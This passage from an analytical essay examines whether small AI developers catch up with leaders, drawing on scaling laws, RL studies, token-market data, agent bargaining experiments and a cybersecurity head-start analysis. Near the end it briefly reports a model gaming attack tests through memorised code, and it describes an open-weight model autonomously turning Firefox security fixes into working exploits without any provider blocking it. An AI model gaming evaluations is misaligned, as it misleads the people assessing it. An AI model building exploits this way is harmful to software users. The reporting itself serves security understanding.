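steps. Length grows as one over the error per step, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can do tasks ten times as long. METR's time horizon is a measure of this kind. For a rough comparison, suppose that each step in a task is a single token and use the reducible losses from the example:

| Measure | Small developer, year 10 | Leader, year 10 | Small developer, year 20 | Leader, year 20 |
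|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing a 10-step task | 36% | 87% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Steps in the longest task completed half the time | 7 | 49 | 56 | 2,900 |

Between year 10 and year 20, the gap between the two developers' models on the ten-step task shrinks from 51 percentage points to 11, while the gap in task length grows from about 40 steps to over 2,800. Real tasks allow more errors, since agents can correct mistakes and most tokens don't have to be exactly right, but the pattern doesn't depend on the precise numbers.

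Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants the work since the last check to be correct, so a cheap model will eventually be good enough. The other wants to leave the agent alone for as long as possible, so the leader's model will always be more useful. A similar difference can appear in safety testing. The share of tests on which a model misbehaves can't fall below zero, but if each failure does more damage as models become more capable, the expected harm can still grow without limit.

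Contests are a further complication, because even a tiny lead can decide who wins.

### How much depends on shared progress?

The small developer in the example catches up only because it gets the same improvements in chips and algorithms as the leader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts past gains from algorithms at 2x to 6x a year. The difference in loss between the two developers after ten years is 0.15 at the 2x rate and 0.03 at the 6x rate. So the speed of shared progress affects the gap much more than the leader's spending does.

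The gains may also be unequal, because the most important new algorithms save less compute in small training runs than in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at $10^{16}$ operations, the gain from algorithmic progress over ten years could be as low as 20-fold, or about 1.35x a year instead of 2.8x. If the small developer improved at that rate while the leader's effective compute still grew 14-fold, the gap would peak at 0.41 after four and a half years and still be 0.30 after ten, over three times as wide as in the original example. This is an extreme case, because $1,000 buys far more than $10^{16}$ operations.

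Fogelson and colleagues reply that algorithms which favour large budgets make the leader's effective compute grow faster, and that their theorems hold however fast it grows. They answer the objection about secret advances by arguing that bounded measures still converge as long as some progress is shared. Both replies are correct about the long run, but an actor that has to compete in the next ten years would still face a gap several times wider.

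Their proof also requires both developers to be on the same curve, with the same ceiling. That isn't guaranteed when models are trained by trial and error.

### Learning beyond human text

The loss law describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human writing. Gundlach and colleagues argue that these models converge because there is only so much to learn from that text, so they all approach the same limit. Reinforcement learning (RL) and training on text written by AI could remove the limit, since a model can then learn things that no person has written down. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their argument holds in that case. They also note that a tiny difference in overall loss can matter a lot. For example, few of the tokens in ordinary text involve arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them.

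The best evidence on RL comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the share of new problems of the same kind that each model solved. That share, $R$, followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

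$R_0$ is the share of problems the model solves before RL, and $A$ is the ceiling on that share. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. So the gains from RL on a given kind of problem also appear to be bounded, which supports the view that capabilities converge.

But the ceiling differed between methods. Using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the ceiling, $A$, from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. Some methods that looked better with little computing power looked worse when Khatri and colleagues extrapolated to a large amount. A small developer that can only afford small tests could therefore choose a method with a low ceiling, and more computing power wouldn't close the gap until it changed the method.

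This disadvantage is probably temporary when the better method is public. The precision fix is easy to copy, and Khatri and colleagues published their whole recipe. They could also predict the outcome of a stable run from its early results. In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours and correctly predicted the next 50,000. But few universities can pay for 50,000 hours on current processors.

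It is also uncertain whether researchers can detect a ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a law to combined pretraining and RL, but the available compute was too small to estimate $A$ reliably. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, give theoretical reasons why both an S-shaped curve and a straight line in $\log C$ can approximate the gains from RL over a limited range. This leaves the main question open, because an S-shaped curve implies convergence while an endless straight line implies a permanent lead. On any fixed set of problems, the line must eventually bend because scores can't exceed 100%. A permanent lead therefore depends on whether the leaders can keep finding harder problems that are worth solving.

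Cheng and colleagues also looked at whether RL teaches a model new ways to reason or only makes it use its existing ones more often. In the second case, the limits of human text still apply. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared how it solved 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, but the original model might have used that strategy if given a hundred attempts.

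The results on hard problems were mixed. In mathematics, the trained model often did better than the original on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when both had 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task at which the original model rarely succeeded, training raised the success rate with 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues show that RL could produce both results just by making existing strategies more or less common. This gives some support to the idea that a limit remains, but they trained for only 200 steps, and the leaders' far longer RL runs might behave differently.

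### How wide is the gap in the meantime?

Fogelson and colleagues accept that a proof about the limit doesn't show when capabilities will converge. They note that on bounded measures the gap first widens and then narrows, so the world could look unequal for a long time before it looks equal. In an illustration using METR's time horizons, they start a leader and a small developer level at GPT-4 in March 2023. They assume the leader's time horizon doubles every seven months, METR's long-run rate, and that the small developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed.

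In Fogelson and colleagues' formula, the gap on tasks that take a person an hour is widest in late 2026, at about 34 percentage points, and the gap on four-hour tasks is widest around the start of 2028, at about 47 points. By March 2033 the gap on one-hour tasks is under 3 points, but the leader's model can do tasks of about 14,000 hours half the time, while the small developer's model can do only 67-hour tasks at that rate. Fogelson and colleagues describe these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts. With a shorter doubling time, the peaks would come sooner. The small developer has a budget the size of GPT-4's, so the curves are optimistic for almost every actor that can't afford to train a frontier model.

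Spending on running models follows similar rules. The success rate on a problem rises with repeated attempts and then levels off, so a richer user's lead on any one task eventually disappears. But a richer user can also run more copies and finish more tasks. A company that can afford a thousand times as many agents as a competitor can get much more done, even if the agents are equally good. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how this affects economic returns.

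The gap in spending could stop growing. Developers can keep multiplying their budgets only if revenue keeps up, so Fogelson and colleagues consider revenue one of the most important measures to watch. If customers stop paying more for better models because the old ones are good enough, the leaders lose their reason to spend more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers exponential growth in computing technically feasible until about 2030 and reports disagreement about what happens after that. The assumption that the leaders will keep pulling away in spending is therefore safest for the next few years. In Fogelson and colleagues' curves, the gap on four-hour tasks peaks during that period.

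## When is "good enough" AI enough, and when does only rank count?

Whether a lasting gap between models matters depends on what people use them for. A use has a ceiling if better models soon stop adding value. It is open-ended if a better model is always worth more, whatever anyone else has, and positional if the value comes from doing better than a rival.

### Uses with a ceiling

People were once surprised that a computer could beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion. Better engines exist, but they don't help someone who just wants an opponent stronger than any human.

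The value of office work can have a ceiling too. Suppose a charity has to translate 1,000 letters, and each acceptable translation is worth $5 to it. A cheap model gets 960 right, worth $4,800, and the leading model gets 990, worth $4,950. The charity gets 97% of the leading model's value from the cheap one, so it shouldn't pay more than $150 extra for the leading model.

This assumes that mistakes do no harm. If the letters contain medical instructions and each bad translation costs the charity $100, the leading model's 30 extra successes are worth another $3,000. So whether a model is good enough depends on the cost of errors as well as on the task.

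### What buyers choose

If many uses have ceilings, buyers should often pass over the best model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy tokens from hundreds of models. It measures ability by the Artificial Analysis index, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 0.24.

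In December 2025 the best model available scored over 0.7. But half the tokens on OpenRouter came from models scoring 0.44 or less, and 90% from models scoring about 0.6 or less. Programmers used the strongest models, averaging 0.51, and people translating text used the weakest, averaging 0.32. Even 0.32 is well above the score of GPT-4, which was the best model until about April 2024.

The prices people paid are harder to interpret. Users doing search engine optimisation, which means trying to get a website ranked above its rivals in search results, paid $1.40 per million input tokens, which fits the idea that people in contests pay for quality. Translation users paid 17 cents and legal users only 16, although law is a standard example of a contest. Perhaps most of the legal work on OpenRouter is reading contracts and filling in forms, where extra quality stops helping beyond a certain point.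 These averages cover one month on one marketplace, so the differences could also come from a few large users.

As prices fell, buyers on average moved to more capable models. If every use had a fixed ceiling, they would have kept the same quality and saved money. Over 2025 the score of the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44, while the average price stayed close to $1 per million input tokens. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis described the same market in a 2026 article, also called *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, a newsletter article by asator, quotes their conclusion that firms are upgrading to more capable models and not simply buying the same intelligence for less.

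This is moderate evidence that many uses haven't reached a ceiling. But the mix of uses may have changed, and programming, which uses the best models, now makes up nearly half the tokens. Many buyers also spend so little that looking for savings isn't worth their time. As Zhu found, new models tend to arrive at about the same price as the ones they surpass, so a buyer can get a better model without paying more.

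Buyers also pay a large premium for closed models. Open-weight models with the same index score cost 87% less, yet their share of tokens was about 25% in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December. The paper's introduction gives the share as consistently below 30%, which doesn't match the August figure. If open and closed models had similar scores, a 25% share of tokens would give open models only about 4% of spending at those prices.

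Demirer and colleagues suggest that the 87% discount may arise because the index misses real differences in ability, or because buyers undervalue open-weight models over weaker brands, privacy worries or poorer support. The longer lags on private tests suggest that the index does miss some differences in ability, but these are unlikely to explain the whole discount.

Comparing price and use across different models also hides some of the effect of price, because better models cost more and attract more users. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, made this kind of comparison. It found that a model with a 10% lower price had only 0.5–0.7% more use, and concluded that closed providers keep their pricing power for critical work.

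Demirer and colleagues instead compared companies hosting the same open-weight model on the same day. A host whose price was 10% lower handled about 12% more tokens. OpenRouter can send requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so some of that difference was not the buyers' own choice. Buyers seem to care much more about price when the product is identical than when it may not be.

Fixed costs are another reason buyers don't always switch. According to MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, they are the main influence on whether firms automate work. Suppose a firm spends $50,000 building a system and $2,000 a year on tokens. A model that costs 90% less would save $1,800 a year, and the firm could easily spend more than that checking the new model's answers. If the firm stays with the expensive model, we can't infer that the cheap one wasn't good enough.

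Small buyers can benefit from open-weight models without using them. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, models a market in which users who get little value from AI switch to a cheap open model and those who get a lot stay with a closed developer's premium one. The developer does best by cutting prices for the users in between, who might otherwise leave.

### Have cheap models paid off yet?

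*Firm Data on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) found that firms reported little effect from AI on productivity or employment over the past three years, though executives expected sizeable effects later. An average over all firms could hide large gains at a few small ones, but it doesn't support the claim that cheap AI has already changed what the typical firm can do.

Small firms are also less likely to use AI at all. In a US Census survey from November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of firms used it for at least one function, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Those firms employed 32% of workers, so larger firms were more likely to use it. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50–60% used it.

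Fixed costs probably explain part of this difference. A $50,000 system costs $5 per employee in a firm of 10,000 people and $5,000 per employee in a firm of ten, no matter how cheap tokens are. Ready-made applications could lower this fixed cost, which would help small firms most. In *KI ist anders*, asator quotes Demirer and colleagues as saying that such applications are still in their infancy in all but a few industries.

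Stock prices provide less direct evidence. *AI Premium* measures each stock's exposure to AI by how closely its returns follow AI use. Buying the most exposed stocks and betting against the least exposed earned about 0.64% a week. This premium was large for exposure to closed models, paying and experienced users, and long prompts, but absent for exposure to open-weight models and casual use.

This could mean that the valuable uses are the ones that need a frontier model. But returns that high (nearly 40% a year, if they continued) may also compensate investors for risk or result from enthusiasm. The premium was also absent in emerging markets, including China. That is weak evidence about poorer users, because share prices don't capture benefits to users such as a village clinic that gets good answers from a free model.

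### Winning against a moving target

In a contest, a player's improvement is worth something only if it changes who wins. A simple formula makes this precise. Give each player a strength, $\gamma$. The chance that player 1 beats player 2 is then

$$P = \frac{\gamma_1}{\gamma_1 + \gamma_2}$$

The contest works like a lottery in which each player holds $\gamma$ tickets and a single draw decides the winner. If the leader holds 3.16 times as many tickets as the follower, the follower wins $1/4.16$, or 24%, of the time.

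The Elo rating, which chess players use, is the same strength on a logarithmic scale:

$$R = 400 \log_{10} \gamma + \text{constant}$$

A gap of 200 points corresponds to a strength ratio of $10^{200/400} \approx 3.16$, and so to a 24% chance for the weaker player. Suppose both players now become 100 times stronger, which adds 800 points to each rating:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's rating | 1,700 | 2,500 |
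| Follower's rating | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| Follower's chance against its own old self | 50% | 99% |
| Follower's chance against the old leader | 24% | 97% |
| Follower's chance against the current leader | 24% | 24% |

The follower now nearly always beats the former leader, but its chance of beating the current leader hasn't changed. It would look much stronger to anyone who compared it with its own past or with last year's champion.

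Fogelson and colleagues count win rate among the bounded measures, on which small developers catch up. This holds against a fixed opponent, such as a human champion, but not against a leader who keeps improving. Researchers have found that Elo ratings rise in line with the logarithm of training compute in Hex, Connect Four and several other games, so strength grows as a power of compute. If strength were proportional to compute, a player with twice its opponent's compute would win two-thirds of their games, and a player with ten times as much would win 91%. A leader whose compute keeps growing faster than its rival's would eventually win almost every game.

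In a contest that can end in a draw, extra strength stops mattering once both players are good enough never to lose. Extra skill also makes no difference in a court case where the facts are so clear that any competent lawyer would get the same result.

At the other extreme, a tiny advantage can decide everything. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest on a test, a close second gets nothing. Small differences matter less when more luck is involved. A player who trails by 10 Elo points still wins 49% of the time, but would lose every time if luck played no part.

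Pilz and colleagues cite fast securities trading as a contest with little room for luck, because a marginally faster trader can exploit a price difference before anyone else. Entertainment is a looser example. Producers compete for limited attention, but better products can also expand the market, so a producer can lose market share and still gain customers.

### When agents bargain with each other

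Researchers can easily stage a contest between AI agents by having them bargain over a price. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate the sale of real products, namely cars, electronics and property. (Shenzhe Zhu is not the Zhu who built the price index.) Both agents knew the retail price. The seller also knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget of between 80% of the wholesale cost and 120% of the retail price. They bargained for up to 30 rounds while another model, GPT-4o, tracked the offers and decided whether they had made a deal.

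Nine models played both roles against each other and against themselves, over 50 products and five budgets, which makes about 20,000 negotiations. To put a price on a weak agent, Zhu and colleagues took DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and paired it with three weaker ones. They compared the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal:

| Buyer | Seller | Discount from retail price | Average payment | Change |
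|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | $1,423,090 | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | $1,452,699 | +2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | $1,454,633 | +2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | $1,438,834 | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | $1,221,980 | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 13.1% | $1,314,796 | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 14B | 11.3% | $1,325,570 | −7% |

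A buyer with a weak agent paid up to about 2% more, or roughly $600 on a $30,000 car. A seller with a weak agent took in 7–14% less. Zhu and colleagues describe this as lost profit, but the figures are for the price paid, so the loss of profit would be larger. Suppose an item retails at $100 and costs the seller $75. Raising the discount from 6.1% to 17.4% cuts the seller's profit by about 60%, from about $19 to less than $8.

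The average payment is also over $1.4 million, so the averages mostly reflect expensive property and may not be a good guide to the price of a laptop.

Throughout the experiment, the seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's model did. Replacing the buyer's model changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while replacing the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. On this evidence, a small shop that sells through a weak agent has more to lose than a customer who buys through one.

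Even here, the agent that ranked first at bargaining didn't earn the most. OpenAI's o3 negotiated the best prices as both seller and buyer, but it closed relatively few deals. GPT-4.1 earned the most in total, about 13 times as much as GPT-3.5.

Some of the losses had nothing to do with the opponent's strength. Qwen2.5 7B agreed to prices above its user's budget in about 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6%. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, did so in 0.4%, which was better than o3. An agent can't do better than always staying within budget, and ordinary payment software could enforce the limit whatever the agent agreed to. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the retail price. Agents with higher budgets also bargained less hard, and their discounts were nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. A user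 could probably avoid much of this by giving the agent a lower limit.

Much of the disadvantage in bargaining may therefore disappear once a small actor has a competent agent, and the rest should depend on the remaining difference in skill. In a separate test with six sizes of Qwen2.5, the larger models got better deals in both roles. But DeepSeek-R1 came out about two years after GPT-3.5, a much wider gap than the six to eight months between today's open-weight and closed models, so the sums at stake between current models may be much smaller. Zhu and colleagues chose not to tune the agents' instructions, though a business surely would.

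### Why the better model doesn't always win

A small actor can gain from AI and still fall behind competitors. Suppose a shop that buys $200,000 of stock a year lets its AI agent negotiate with suppliers who have stronger agents, and pays 2% more as a result. The extra $4,000 goes to the suppliers. If the agent also saves the owner 200 hours of work worth $30 an hour, that time is worth $6,000, so the shop ends up $2,000 better off. The owner should probably still use the agent. But if a competing chain uses a better agent and gets its stock for less, the shop may lose customers, which could cost it more than the saved time is worth.

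Most real contests also turn on more than the quality of the model. Suppose a law firm with the weaker model has a 24% chance of winning when the argument decides the case and a 50% chance when the facts decide it. If the argument decides one case in five, the firm's overall chance is

$$0.2 \times 24\% + 0.8 \times 50\% \approx 45\%$$

Using the weaker model then lowers a party's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, compared with 26 if the outcome depended only on argument. Nobody seems to know how much outcomes really depend on argument, and this must differ a lot between a parking fine and a patent dispute.

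Cheap AI can also change how people compete for a good deal. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to lower the cost of searching for deals, communicating and making contracts. A buyer whose agent collects offers from twenty sellers may get a lower price than one whose stronger agent haggles with a single seller, because the twenty sellers compete with each other. They also warn of congestion and of sellers obscuring their prices. Sellers may stop answering if every buyer's agent asks for twenty offers, and a stronger agent could be better at finding the real price when sellers obscure it.

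On the other hand, equal models don't make equal contestants if one side can run more copies. Suppose each copy produces one idea of random quality, and the side with the best idea wins. Every copy is equally likely to have the best idea, so a side with $n_1$ copies beats a side with $n_2$ copies with probability

$$\frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

The lottery formula applies here too, with copies as tickets. A company that runs 3.16 times as many copies of the same open-weight model as its rival has the same advantage as a player with a 200-point lead. If it ran 100 times as many, the rival would have a 1% chance of winning.

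That is the most that copies can help, because copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to recognise the best one. Fogelson and colleagues cite work on board games in which extra computing during play eventually stopped raising a player's Elo rating. Copies help most with work that people can divide up, such as searching a million documents before a trial, and least when a judge reads one brief of limited length.

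### Leads that outlast better models

Pilz and colleagues give Google as an example of lock-in. It built its chatbot Bard into its search engine and office software, which can make it harder for customers to switch to an equally good rival. A company can also use early profits to lower its costs through scale, or try to exclude smaller competitors. These advantages matter even when a use has a ceiling, because the leader may already have the customers by the time followers reach that ceiling.

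The purchase data are mixed on how strong this effect is. On OpenRouter, lock-in looks weak. The ten most popular models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of tokens, and none of them existed that February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point that year. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its data are a poor test of lock-in.

Azure customers were less likely to use several models. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of the firms used only one model in a given month. For most of the others, a single model accounted for over 90% of usage, which suggests that they were only trying out the other models.

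Customers also tend to stay with the same developer when they upgrade. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of other developers' models hardly fell. MIT FutureTech reports the same pattern more generally. This could be lock-in, but programmers may have had good reasons to prefer Claude. Some kept using Claude 3.7 after Claude 4 came out, although they could easily have upgraded without leaving Anthropic. If customers stayed even when a rival model was clearly better for their own work and no more expensive, preference for the product would be a much less plausible explanation.

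A small developer that can't win customers with an equally good general model can specialise. Pilz and colleagues list smaller models that beat GPT-4 in niches such as finance and coding but do much worse overall. Specialising works as long as the leader's general model doesn't overtake the specialist model in its field.

### Sorting the uses

A user can sort most uses of AI by asking whether they would be worse off if a rival got a better model. If so, the use is at least partly positional. If not, the use is open-ended if the user would still pay noticeably more for a better model, and has a ceiling if they wouldn't.

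| Use | Kind | Reason | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing chess against people | Ceiling | A phone already beats everyone | No |
| Translating routine letters | Ceiling | The reader only has to understand the letter | Little, unless errors are costly |
| Copying figures from invoices | Ceiling | Nothing beats getting every figure right | No |
| Filtering abusive posts | Ceiling | A weak model already catches most of them | Yes: abusers can use AI to get past the filter |
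| Advice on common illnesses | Ceiling | Correct advice can't become more correct | Yes: rare illnesses are harder, and mistakes are serious |
| Writing software | Open-ended | Better models can do longer jobs unsupervised | Yes: short, checked jobs have a ceiling |
| Scientific research | Open-ended | There are always harder problems | Yes: patents and credit go to whoever is first |
| Search engine optimisation | Positional | Only one site can come top | No |
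| Bargaining over a price | Positional | One side's gain is the other's loss | Partly: rival offers can replace skill |
| Election campaigning | Positional | Candidates compete for the same votes | Yes: messages may change few votes |
| Litigation | Positional | One side's victory is the other's defeat | Yes: the facts often decide |
| Fast securities trading | Positional | The quickest trader takes the opportunity | No |

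Software is probably the most important disputed case, because it accounts for so much of current use. Programmers chose better models than anyone else in the OpenRouter data, which suggests that they gain from extra quality. But the models they chose had an average score of 0.51, far below the best available, so much of their work must either not benefit from models above a certain quality or have a tight budget.

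The same lesson can also serve both kinds of use. A pupil who wants to understand algebra needs an AI tutor that explains it well, and loses nothing if other pupils have a better one. But if the pupil is competing for one of 50 university places, the quality of the other pupils' tutors matters a great deal.

People who think "good enough" is enough and people who think only rank counts disagree most about who sets the standard. The reader of a routine letter sets the standard for it, and that reader's needs hardly change. But a small design agency's customers compare its work with competitors' work, so the standard rises as competitors get better models. A use of AI that seemed to need only a fixed level of capability then depends on how the agency's model ranks against others. The models buyers chose got better in 2025, which fits this account but also fits a simple preference for better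 work.

One way to tell these apart is to follow the same use over several years. If translators keep choosing models that score about 0.32 while the best models improve, the ceiling is real. If they move to higher-scoring models as the best ones improve, even though their readers' needs haven't changed, competition is the more likely explanation.

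## Does a lead of a few months let defenders prepare?

Computer security is a good place to test both views of "good enough". It is a contest, so a small actor's rank should matter. It also has a threshold, because once a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, people can do damage with it even if somebody else has a much better model. A harmful capability reaches the leading developers first and most other people some months later. During those months, defenders may have it to themselves.

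### Using the interval

Pilz and colleagues describe the time before a harmful capability spreads to malicious or careless people as a critical period. They want large developers to share information with governments during that time and to use their leading models to find vulnerabilities before others can exploit them with weaker models.

Toner named this interval the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She starts from the falling cost of any fixed level of performance. A government that wants to know who leads in AI can watch the few companies with the largest computing clusters. But to stop terrorists from ever getting a model that helps them attack a power grid, it would have to restrict a fixed level of capability, which needs less computing every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium,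 until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner would therefore use limited restrictions to delay the spread of a capability and give people time to prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argues for adaptation to complement restrictions on the models themselves. In Toner's account, the buffer starts when people can clearly see a capability coming, which may be before any model has it. Forecasting a capability a month earlier would then give defenders as much extra time as delaying its release by a month.

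Toner doesn't promise that this will work. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or operators of critical infrastructure could change their practices too slowly.

For software, defenders prepare by finding the flaws, writing fixes and getting users to install them. A lead of a few months is enough only if they can do all of this in that time.

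### How long is the interval?

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months. AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

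AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a leading model for this kind of work. DeepSeek's lag on this attack was therefore at least seven months, and the headline range applies only to GLM-5.2.

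Other methods give similar figures. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. *Import AI 452* summarises a study that measured how long an attack task a model can complete half the time, and that put Z.ai's earlier GLM-5 at 5.7 months behind. Barry used a version of the ECI for cybersecurity, based on about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can build exploits, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. (An exploit is a program that turns a flaw into an attack.)

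| Source | Open-weight model | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | A 32-step attack | Just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | A 32-step attack | At least 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Its own set of tests | 4 |
| Study in *Import AI 452* | GLM-5 | Length of task | 5.7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | About fifteen benchmarks | 6 to 7 |

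AISI warns that its results don't support conclusions about other capabilities or predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI's simulated networks also have no active defenders, so a model's progress in them is a poor guide to how it would do against a well-run company.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

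Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Counting back from then, Barry's result puts it level with the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help, and write that GLM-5.3 is also strong at this. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Both descriptions could be right, since a somewhat weaker model may also be able to build such exploits, but less reliably. An attacker only needs a model that can do the job, so the useful head start in this case was about four months, from Mythos Preview in April to GLM-5.3 in August.

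GLM-5.3 may be less capable on unfamiliar software than its scores suggest. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In separate tests on finding planted flaws in open-source code, the model's memory of the original code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too. Such memory also helps someone attacking a popular open-source program, but not someone attacking a company's private software.

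### What defenders did with their head start

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched* counts roughly 50 partners, and Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Mythos.

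Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to the model, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. A well-staffed developer can evidently fix a great many bugs in four months.

Mozilla thinks this could shift the advantage from attackers to defenders. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that attackers have been ahead because they need to find only one way in, while defenders have too much code to check. An attacker could spend months of skilled work on a single bug and be fairly sure that nobody else would find it. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla's argument that this advantage shrinks once machines can cheaply find any bug a person can find.

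A simple example shows why going first helps. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that a model can find, and each search with it has an 80% chance of finding each flaw. If the defender searches once and fixes what it finds, about 20 flaws remain, and an attacker searching once with the same model would find about 16 of them. If the defender does this three times before the attacker gets the model, on average less than one flaw remains. In practice more would remain, because some flaws are harder to find than others.

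A better model can also find flaws that weaker ones miss. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 new critical flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla had already examined with several generations of leading models, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. Defenders can stay ahead if they keep getting each new model first, but they need to search again with each one.

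Fixing a software flaw takes longer than finding it. Someone who discovers a serious flaw customarily gives the developer up to 90 days to release a fix before making the flaw public, as The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* explains. A developer who takes all 90 days uses up three months of a four-month lead before users can install the fix.

### When the fix gives the flaw away

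Open-source developers often publish a fix in the program's code before they ship the update to users. During this "patch gap", an attacker can study the change and work out what was wrong. This used to take a lot of skill and time.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could build an exploit from public security fixes on its own. They and colleagues at Epoch AI gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and everything public on the day that version came out. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that could take a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, reports that nobody helped the model after an initial instruction.

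It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, the fastest took 12 hours, and no provider blocked the work.

The $1,000 is the cost of one more attack for somebody who has already prepared. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on Firefox including preparation and early tests, or about $17,000 per version, and an attacker starting from nothing would have to pay some of that. The six successes aren't independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same additional flaw, which nobody had published. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October in Firefox 159.0, so future attacks of this kind should be harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about the same spending, though Ament and colleagues think a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

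Even at $17,000, this is a serious problem for Mozilla's traditional strategy, which was to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. It also means that finding flaws faster can help attackers, because every fix Mozilla publishes is a clue for anybody still able to attack the old version, and Mozilla published far more fixes in 2026.

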